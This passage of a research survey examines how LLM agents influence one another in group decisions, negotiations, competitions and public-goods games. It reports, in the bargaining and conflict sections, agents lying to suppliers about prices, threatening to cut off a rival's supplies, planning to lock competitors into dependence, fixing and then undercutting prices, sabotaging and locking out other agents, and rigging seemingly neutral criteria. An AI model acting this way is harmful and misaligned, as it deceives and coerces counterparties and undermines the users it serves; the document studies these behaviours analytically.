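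For the group to succeed, the agent with the decisive fact has to realize that it is decisive and mention it, and the others have to give it more weight than the apparent consensus. The scores alone don't show which step failed, but checking the transcripts for the fact would. The group could not have followed its best-informed member if the fact was never mentioned, but it ignored that member if the fact came up and the group still voted against it.

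Teams can do much better when they know which agent holds which facts. In a version of the student election where each agent had inside information on one candidate, teams' error was 66% higher than that of a single agent with all the information. When Pappu, El and colleagues told the team which agent knew about which candidate, the gap fell to 17%, even with their older models.

Listening to a lone voice is risky because it may be lying. Anthropic tested this separately with an agent that relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting or more sceptical towards everyone would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that a capable enough model can learn whom to trust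 without trusting more or less overall.

All the agents in each hidden-profile group ran on the same model, so the experiment didn't test whether a Mythos agent would dominate weaker ones. The result suggests that more capable agents may be better at following a teammate that knows something they don't, which would spread influence instead of concentrating it.

### Recognizing a right answer

These experiments differ in how easily an agent could tell that another was right. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) gives a formula for why that should matter. Let s be a team's ability to select its best answer, from 0 if it picks at random to 1 if it always succeeds. Adding a member changes the expected quality of the team's output by

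s × (change in the best available answer) + (1 − s) × (change in the average answer)

Suppose a fourth agent with a quality of 50 joins a team of three whose average quality is 70. The average drops by 5 points to 65. If the newcomer's occasional good ideas raise the quality of the best available answer by 4 points, the team benefits only if s is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams that had learned how to organize their discussions. Each team had three different models. One member studied earlier discussions and proposed better ways to run them, such as having each agent check a specific step in another's work. The team kept up to ten of these strategies and used them on new problems.

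On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the team averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for its strongest member. Always picking a correct answer when any member had one on its own would have scored 59.0%. In one problem, o3-mini found the right method but counted five prime numbers instead of six. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the result. None of the three had reached the correct answer alone. In another problem, two agents shared a wrong answer and only Claude had the right one. Claude showed that their solution required a sequence to have a term numbered −19, and both changed their answers.

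A second team, working on science, general knowledge and logic, averaged 72.8%, against 65.9% for its strongest member. Part of these gains came from doing more work. A single agent that carried out all the steps itself, with about the same amount of computing, scored 58.7% in mathematics and physics and 72.1% in the other subjects, where the team had almost no advantage over it.

The researchers measured how recognizable correct reasoning was by showing ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and counting how often they picked the right one. Across eight benchmarks, the team tended to improve more on its strongest member where these models picked the right solution more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match).

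This correlation is suggestive but not strong evidence. The judges were small or old models, and on seven of the eight benchmarks they picked the right solution only 42% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, so the order of the benchmarks depends on small differences. Teams may also gain more where their strongest member does badly because they have more room to improve. In the same data, the strongest member's accuracy has a rank correlation of −0.76 with the team's gain. An experiment could separate the two explanations by making the same problems easier or harder to check and measuring whether the gain changes.

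These teams also had a leader. The member that had scored highest on the training problems designed the strategies and chose the final answer. It seems a team can beat its strongest member even when that member has most of the authority.

### Expert dilution and the strong model's pull

In the naming game, the strongest model usually won even though there was no reasoning for the other agents to recognize, so recognizable reasoning can't fully explain influence. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models win because they repeat the majority's choice more consistently, which would explain their influence equally well whether that choice was right or wrong.

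Groups therefore seem to respond both to reasons they can check and to signals that may have nothing to do with the truth, such as how many agents agree and how consistent and confident they are. These signals matter more when reasons are hard to check, but when checking is easy, one agent with a good reason can overturn a majority, as Claude did with the impossible term number.

On this account, the expert in the Moon task lost because it was outnumbered three to one and its ranking was difficult to verify. The strong model in the naming game started with as many agents as each of its rivals, so its greater consistency could decide the outcome. Agents in the Moon task could also compromise on a rank between 5th and 13th, while those in the naming game had no way to compromise between two meaningless labels. Expert dilution and the strong model's pull are therefore compatible, since the first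 involves a better-informed member that is outnumbered and the second involves a more capable model in equal numbers.

The hidden-profile results fit less well, because most groups missed the right option even though an agent with all the facts could easily recognize it. Agents also have to share what they know before anyone can recognize the right option.

None of these experiments separates capability from information within one group. A tester could do this by mixing strong and weak models, giving the decisive facts to a strong agent in half of the runs and to a weak one in the other half. The test should be repeated with answers that are easy to check and answers that are hard to check. A group that follows its best-informed member will side with whichever agent has the facts. If the group sides with the strong agent even when a weak one has them, the strong agent has more influence than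 its knowledge justifies.

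## Checking who gains in bargaining, competition and conflict

In most of the experiments so far, the agents had no reason to oppose one another. Agents that negotiate or compete usually work for different people, so one can gain at another's expense. The winner may get better terms, such as a lower price, from an agent that was free to refuse the deal. It may make the other agent dependent, so that refusing a demand would leave that agent worse off than giving in. Or it may exclude the other agent by force, for example by locking it out of a shared machine. Dependence and exclusion are forms of control because they let the winner get its way against the other agent's wishes, but better terms are not, however large the gain.

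### Where bargaining power comes from

Suppose two agents are dividing a gain of $100. They take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes the money worth less to them. An agent with a discount factor, δ, of 0.9 values $1 in the next round at 90 cents now. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, each agent offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. The agent that makes the first offer then gets a share of

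(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ is its own discount factor and δ₂ is the other agent's. If both are 0.9, the first agent gets $52.63. If the other agent's factor falls to 0.4, the first agent gets $93.75. If the first agent is the impatient one, it gets only $15.63. Capability does not appear in this formula, just as it does not appear in the DeGroot model.

The deal an agent gets also depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose a seller has an offer of $40 for a used bicycle, and the buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $80. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if they split the gain evenly, they settle on $60. If someone else then offers the seller $60, an even split moves the price to $70, although the seller's agent argues no better than before.

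Greater capability can help an agent find such alternatives, or make them up. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has a test called Vending-Bench in which models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The second supplier matched the false price.

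### Whether agents use that power

Small models seem to use a strong bargaining position poorly. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate with copies of themselves over the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six versions of the scenario, they gave one or both sides either a good alternative to the deal and plenty of time, or a bad alternative and little time.

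A seller in a strong position should get a higher price than one in a weak position, but this didn't happen when the agents also had details about the house and its neighbourhood. The median price was $225,000 in both cases for GPT-4o-mini and $235,000 in both for GPT-4.1-nano. With o4-mini, the strong seller got $226,300 and the weak one $235,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only small models, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

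Newer models do respond to patience. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both knew each side's discount factor, a measure of its patience.

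When each model negotiated with itself, impatient buyers facing patient sellers got 40% of the gain, and patient buyers facing impatient sellers got 71%. A version of the theory that allows for the buyer's private information predicts about 13% and 91%. The agents' results differed in the direction the theory predicts but stayed much closer to an even split, rather like the teams that compromised with their expert in the Moon task.

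Liang and Xu report that patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how these agents split the gain, and capability for only 8%. But the experiment's four factors together explained just 15% of all the variation. Both agents in each negotiation ran on the same model, so neither could benefit from being more capable than the other.

The discount factors, which set how patient each agent was, were numbers in the agents' instructions, so whoever deploys an agent can change its bargaining power by editing a line of text. In negotiations between GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer's average share ranged from about 26% to 67% depending on the agents' patience. Swapping the models' roles changed that share by about 17 percentage points. A weaker agent may therefore get more than a stronger one if it loses less by waiting.

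Liang and Xu set the outside options to zero, so their results don't show how well capable models use or find alternatives.

### What a stronger agent is worth in a deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people trading their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend and negotiated with the other agents on Slack without consulting anyone.

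Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The same items were on offer in all four markets, so Anthropic could estimate how the model affected an item's price. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given a median price of only $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. In one case, the same seller and buyer traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also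 better at finding good opportunities.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. When the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other compared their whole sets of deals, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that difference could be chance or could reflect a real preference for Opus.

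In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage among older models. Their agents haggled over real products, including cars, electronics and houses, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Among six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated what a weak agent costs its user. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 bought from three weaker models, it paid them on average 9.5% less than it paid a copy of itself. Weak buyers paid DeepSeek-R1 up to about 2% more than it paid when buying from its copy. Zhu and colleagues describe the 9.5% as lost profit, but their table shows it is a fall in the sale price. The sellers' costs didn't change, so their profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

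The agent that negotiated the best prices didn't always make the most profit. OpenAI's o3 was the best at moving prices in its favour, but it closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit as a seller.

Liang and Xu's negotiations between two OpenAI models show that the value of a better agent depends on whom it faces:

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
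| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% |

Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by about 10 percentage points against the weaker seller but only about 3 against the stronger one. The stronger model got more in either role, but never close to everything.

The pattern was less simple when the leading models of the three companies negotiated with one another:

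| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did better than GPT-5.2 as a buyer but much worse as a seller. Liang and Xu infer that capability rank doesn't determine who gains when the models come from different companies. But all three models tested were their companies' top models, so the experiment shows only that models of roughly the same rank can bargain very differently. Liang and Xu didn't match a clearly stronger model from one company against a weaker one from another.

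More capable models also produced more total gain for the two sides to divide. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the leading ones achieved 98.9% of the possible gain and the weakest group 91.0%. In 19.2% of negotiations, models in the weakest group accepted deals that lost money for one side, which the leading models never did. A firm with a weak agent can therefore lose money even if the other side doesn't try to exploit it.

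### How stronger agents get better terms

Working out what the other side wants may not be enough for a more capable agent to win a negotiation. In the experiments in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents often did this early but rarely used the knowledge to trade one concession for another. Opening offers and small accommodations had more effect on the result.

The successful agents in the other studies also used fairly simple methods. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several agents bid. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. As the seller, GPT-5.2 held out about 0.4 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the gain in its first offers.

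If an ambitious first offer and a little patience explain most of the advantage, a weaker agent could copy them. General advice to be tough may not be enough, though. Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain aggressively, with no clear effect on prices or the chance of a sale. A better test would give a weak model a specific opening price and a minimum number of rounds to wait, then measure how much of the advantage remained.

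Refusing to compromise at all can also fail. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), two agents had to agree on a meeting time. Normally, one of them, Agent A, gave up its preferred time in nearly every run, and the two chose a time that suited both. Agent A gave up its preferred time in 19% to 38% of runs when it tried to persuade the other agent, and in only 1% to 3% when it used coercion.

In all 2,062 runs that ended without a meeting, Agent A held on to its preferred time until the end. Whether the two agents reached a deal depended on which model the other agent ran on. Agent A could block any time except the one it preferred, but it couldn't make the other agent accept that one. The bakery's agent had a similar power to block when it could withhold approval for the van's route.

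### Making a competitor dependent

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send payments. Andon Labs tells them to make as much money as they can. *Andon Labs*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, quotes a harsher version of the instructions, under which only the most profitable agents would continue after a year and the rest would be shut down. The models in the Arena therefore acted under heavy pressure to make a profit.

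According to the summary, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists using supplies to dictate a rival's prices among the practices seen in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

The control such a threat gives depends on the rival's alternatives. Suppose the rival buys soda from another agent for $1.35 a bottle and could get it from an ordinary supplier for $1.50. Losing the cheaper supply would cost it 15 cents a bottle, so it has no reason to obey a demand that costs more than that. The threat would be much stronger if the machine stood empty for two weeks while the rival found a new supplier.

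An observer should therefore check what else the rival could have done and compare its prices before and after the threat. The agent had some control if the prices moved only because the rival feared losing its supplies, but if they didn't move, it only attempted to gain control.

Claude Fable 5 clearly tried to gain control over a competitor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its plan to profit from the competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 also started every price-fixing agreement in its five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted some of these offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

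When a competitor broke a price agreement, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war and pointed out that it and its ally had much larger reserves. The side with more money can afford losses for longer. Andon Labs found no case in which Opus 4.8 tried to control a rival's supplies.

Attempts to make a rival dependent didn't increase steadily as models improved. Andon Labs saw them in Opus 4.7, found none in Opus 4.8, and saw them again in Fable 5. How a developer trains a model probably matters here as much as what the model can do. Some models reasoned that they were in a simulation, so nobody would really be hurt. Those models might behave differently in a real business.

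### When the stronger agent loses

Each model also plays Vending-Bench alone, which measures its capability at exactly this task. The solo results below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and September post, and the July Arena results come from the Japanese site TechFeed.

| Arena round | Model | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
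| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

In July, Opus 5 had the best solo score but lost to GPT-5.6 Sol. A third model, Kimi K3, came last with about $3,200. Opus 5's solo lead was small compared with the margins of error (about $2,100 for its own score and $1,300 for GPT-5.6 Sol's), so the two may have been about equally capable. In September, GPT-6 Sol had a much larger solo lead and won three of the four Arena games. The other two models finished within $200 of each other. Two rounds are too few to establish a rule, but a large lead in capability seems to predict the winner better than a small one.

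GPT-5.6 Sol also deceived its rivals. Reece (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that all three models were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest machine, so one cent can decide a sale. If three machines share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes about 22 cents per customer. A machine that attracts every customer at $2.14 makes 64 cents. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on the "ruthless" Claude Opus 5, reports that its water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched a rival's lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked it to punish Opus 5. The management never intervened in anything, so the agents had no way to enforce an agreement.

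By Dahl's rule of thumb, GPT-5.6 Sol had some power over its rivals if they kept their prices at $2.15 because of its proposal. But it had no lasting control, because Opus 5 could see the lower price and match it.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements with its rivals. The article presents the model's record balance of $11,182 as a competitive result, but Opus 5 earned it playing alone, so the broken agreements don't explain it. They also didn't win Opus 5 the July round.

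The newer models behaved differently. Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times and rejected the idea each time. Andon Labs found no collusion by GPT-6 Sol either, though the model lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol's large lead in September shows that an agent can get well ahead of its competitors without controlling them. Whether an agent could later turn such a lead into control depends partly on whether its gains compound.

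### When agents' orders conflict

Research on how agents come to dominate one another predates these tests. In 2024, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues trained groups of simple, competing agents using reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. The agents developed dominance hierarchies like the pecking order among chickens and passed them on to new groups. In *Artificial Leviathan*, also from 2024, Dai, Zhang and colleagues placed language-model agents in a survival game. The agents first fought over resources but eventually gave power to a sovereign, after which their society became more peaceful.

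Later work has given agents real software and tools. In one experiment, Anthropic ordered three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, so no result could satisfy all three orders. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended. It ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one agent refused to take part, and by truce when all three agreed on a way to resolve it. In the remaining runs, the agents never settled the conflict.

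Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologized, removed the obstacles they had created for one another and asked a human to step in. No agent controlled the outcome in those runs, because all three had handed the decision back to a person.

The 98% figure makes the Mythos 5 runs look more peaceful than they were. In some of them, one agent ended the conflict by force and held control for a time, then gave it up and agreed to a truce. The final outcome doesn't show this, so the test should also record whether any agent shut out the others during a run and for how long. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly and aren't necessarily better at cooperating.

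The three agents in each run used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a strong agent would defeat weaker ones. It only compares separate groups of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 agents. A mixed version could put one Mythos 5 agent on a system with two weaker Sonnet 4.6 agents, first with equal permissions and then with greater permissions for the Sonnet agents. If the Mythos 5 agent prevailed only when permissions were equal, permissions would matter more than capability.

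Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner take over the code. In one run, the agent working in Rust expected Rust to win such a contest and looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour its own version. The other two agents lost, accepted the result and gave up on their users' original orders. They could have refused the contest, so the Rust agent didn't control them, but its choice of criteria may have decided whose orders the program would follow.

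## Checking who contributes and who free-rides

An agent that could outbargain all the others may still end up doing their work, as the florist's agent did most of the planning in the delivery-van example. Economists have a theory of how this happens, which applies even if the weaker agents have no power over the strong one.

### Why the work may fall to the strongest agent

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) examines public goods, which all members of a group can use whether or not they helped provide them. When members benefit unequally from such a good, the one that benefits most may find some of it worth providing even at its own expense. The smaller members then already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they add nothing. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. In 1966, he and Richard Zeckhauser used it to explain why the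 larger members of NATO spent a larger share of their income on defence.

A low cost of contributing can have the same effect as a large benefit. Suppose three agents share a file of checked facts. Each values a file of size G at 2 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm, so one more unit is worth about 2/G. Adding a unit costs the capable agent 0.5 and each of the other two 1.

Each agent adds to the file as long as another unit is worth more to it than it costs. The capable agent stops when 2/G = 0.5, so when the file holds G = 4 units. The other two agents would each stop at 2 units, so they add nothing to a file that already has 4.

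| Agent | Units it would want at its own cost | Units it provides | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Each of the others | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.77 |

The efficient amount is 12, because all three agents benefit from each unit and their combined value for one more, 6/G, falls to 0.5 only at 12 units. The group's total payoff would then be 8.9 instead of 6.3. But if the capable agent provided all 12 units itself, its own payoff would be about −1.03. The others would have to give it about 0.90 each to leave it no worse off than before, and they would still be better off, with about 4.07 each.

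The capable agent does all the work in both cases, so an uneven workload alone doesn't show that the others are exploiting it. The cases differ in how much the agent produces and whether the others pay for it.

The capable agent determines the size of the file, but it can't make the others contribute. Threatening to stop working wouldn't help, because if the others waited, the capable agent would do better to give in. If it could commit to adding nothing, the others would make 2 units between them and it would get 1.39 instead of 0.77. It would therefore gain more here from being able to refuse convincingly than from being good at the work.

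*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents a general theory in which members with the same tastes contribute only if their wealth is above some threshold. Moving a little money from one contributor to another doesn't change the total, because the one who gains money gives that much more and the other gives that much less. If agents behaved like this, shifting some computing budget between two that already contribute wouldn't change the total contributed.

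The example depends on several assumptions. If one of the weaker agents valued the file at 5 ln G, it would make 5 units itself and the capable agent would free-ride. If a usage limit stopped the capable agent after 1 unit, the others would add one more unit between them. If all the agents wanted the highest total payoff, the capable one would make 12 units and nobody would be free-riding.

The result also reverses if the provider can exclude the others. Without access to the file, the other two would make 2 units together and end up with 0.39 each if they split the cost. Each would therefore pay up to about 2.39 for access to the 4 units. The capable agent could end up with about 5.5, and the others would depend on it. A model in Vending-Bench Arena tried to create a similar dependence by controlling its customers' supplies.

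### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In the standard experiment, the linear public-goods game, each agent receives an endowment e and chooses a contribution cᵢ. Its payoff is

πᵢ = e − cᵢ + (α/N) Σⱼ cⱼ

where N is the number of agents and α, a number between 1 and N, multiplies whatever they contribute. With seven agents, an endowment of 20 tokens and α = 1.6, a contributor gets back only 0.23 for each token it gives. If all seven give everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps its tokens while the others give everything, it gets 47.4 and they get 27.4. In theory nobody contributes, and a more capable agent would do so only if its costs were less than 23% of the usual amount.

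In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this game for 15 rounds with seven agents using the same model. In each round, the agents also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider if it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders |
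|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

None of the four models without special training in reasoning had any free-riders. The reasoning models gave less on average, which led Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues to conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation. But o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, so the table doesn't show that more reasoning always reduces cooperation. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so their lower contributions could be due to something else about how that company trained them.

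Newer models don't follow a simple rule either. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model explained more of the variation than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

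Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smaller Haiku models about 40%. The closest thing to a test of reasoning is the comparison between the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time, and its thinking version, which cooperated 26.5% of the time. The 2025 result therefore looks more like a property of certain models than a general effect of reasoning.

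Average cooperation rates can also hide calculated behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through round nine, but never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models such as Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 tended to respond more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They always cooperated in a version of the game where cooperating was best for each player individually.

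### Selfish instructions in large groups

The agents in these games mostly had no instructions about whose interests to serve. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies that put either the group or the individual first. Each model then turned its strategies into programs, so the researchers could run groups of 4 to 256 agents without calling a language model for every move.

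The instruction made a large difference. Across all possible histories of a short public-goods game with four players, Claude's group-minded strategies contributed 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. For GPT the figures were 67% and 9%, and for Gemini 39% and 14%. But groups of only selfish Gemini strategies did fairly well in the longer game, while groups of only selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result.

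Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others whose agents earned more. They ran the simulation for a public-goods game, a common-pool game and a collective-risk game. In the collective-risk game, at least half of the group has to contribute to avert a disaster. Welfare below runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

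| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 60% | 89% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 82% | 91% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 44% | 81% |

Group size matters partly because contributors get less back in larger groups. In this public-goods game, contributors got back half of each unit they gave in a group of 4, but 0.03 of it in a group of 64. In small groups, some users were also grouped only with cooperators and earned enough for others to copy them.

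Selfish GPT users made up 65% of the final population in the large public-goods groups and 80% in the collective-risk ones. They spread by doing slightly better than their neighbours while total payoffs collapsed, so they gained neither control nor much profit. Real users may keep an assistant for reasons other than its earnings, so the simulation shows only where imitation could lead.

### When a group has to reach a target

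In a collective-risk game, the group must reach a threshold, so one missing contribution can make everyone's effort fail. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six agents start with 40 units each and can give 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. An agent that gives xᵢ in total keeps 40 − xᵢ if the group reaches 120. If the group falls short, every agent loses its savings with probability p, so its expected payoff is (1 − p)(40 − xᵢ).

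If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, it gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p), where p is the risk. Reaching the target is better for the group only when the risk is above 50%. At zero risk, any contribution is a pure loss.

When grouped with copies of themselves, four of the five models gave about an equal share at every positive risk level. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B still gave 18 to 21 units and Grok 4.20 gave 37, while GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and told the agents that only their own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk and Qwen gave about 5 units, but Grok still gave 37. Contributing is therefore weak evidence that an agent wants to help the group, because it may be splitting the target equally out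 of habit.

The researchers also mixed two models in the same group. Grok gave the most and earned less than every model it played with. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units, about half its usual share. Claude and Gemini also gave less, but mainly because they stopped once the group had reached the target, after which more money would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, which looks more like free-riding.

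The other agents exploited Grok 4.20's generosity, which is not quite Olson's case of the small exploiting the great. Nothing suggests that Grok 4.20 was the most capable of the five models, and contributing required the same sacrifice from every agent. A designer who saw one agent contributing on behalf of the rest could easily mistake its generosity for greater ability.

A single agent that gave too little could also make the whole group fail. Qwen often gave its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When a group gives exactly enough, any member can make the project fail by giving less, much as the bakery's agent could block a route.

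### Taking too much from a shared resource

In a common-pool game, free-riding means taking too much from a shared stock. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a formula that is also common in research on fisheries:

R(t+1) = R⁺ + rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K)

R⁺ is the stock left after the agents harvest, K is the maximum stock, and r is the growth rate. The stock grows fastest when it is at half its maximum. If K = 100 and r = 0.5, a stock of 50 grows by 12.5 per round, a stock of 20 grows by 8, and an empty stock never recovers.

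GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) was an early test of this kind for language models. Its agents harvested, talked and reflected over many rounds, and most groups failed to preserve the shared resource. They did better with a "universalization" prompt, which described what would happen to the lake if everyone fished above a certain amount. The models tested are now old, so GovSim's failure rates are weak evidence about current ones.

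Overuse still occurs, however. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents managed a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had to keep up its own electricity supply and could store energy, cut its demand, add to the reserve or draw from it. The agents had information that heavy use could damage the reserve for everyone, but they couldn't communicate. All four ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or Grok 4.3.

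The groups preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as they needed energy. When their combined need exceeded its fastest possible regrowth by 20%, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. This happened on average between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model. They then had to buy power from the grid, and at least 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the overuse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the current one, but would drain it at 90%. The groups in the experiment behaved like the less patient agents. They may have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve regrew, but the experiment can't separate these causes. More reasoning effort greatly reduced Gemini's overuse but made no clear difference for GPT or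 Grok.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents more power over a shared pool of money that could double each round, up to a limit. A "boss" chose after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last but could take everything left. All four agents ran on the same model. Each figure below is the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

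| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The powerful agent exploited the others here, which is the reverse of what Olson predicted. Unlike Olson's great member, who has an advantage in providing something, the king has an advantage in taking it. Greater capability could bring either advantage, so an observer has to check whether the strong agent's skill helps it provide or take.

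Controlling the group didn't necessarily make the king rich. GPT-5 groups with a king earned 185 in total, while groups of equals earned 925, or about 231 per agent. Even if the kings had received the entire 185, they would have earned less on average than a member of a group of equals.

### Free-riding or something else

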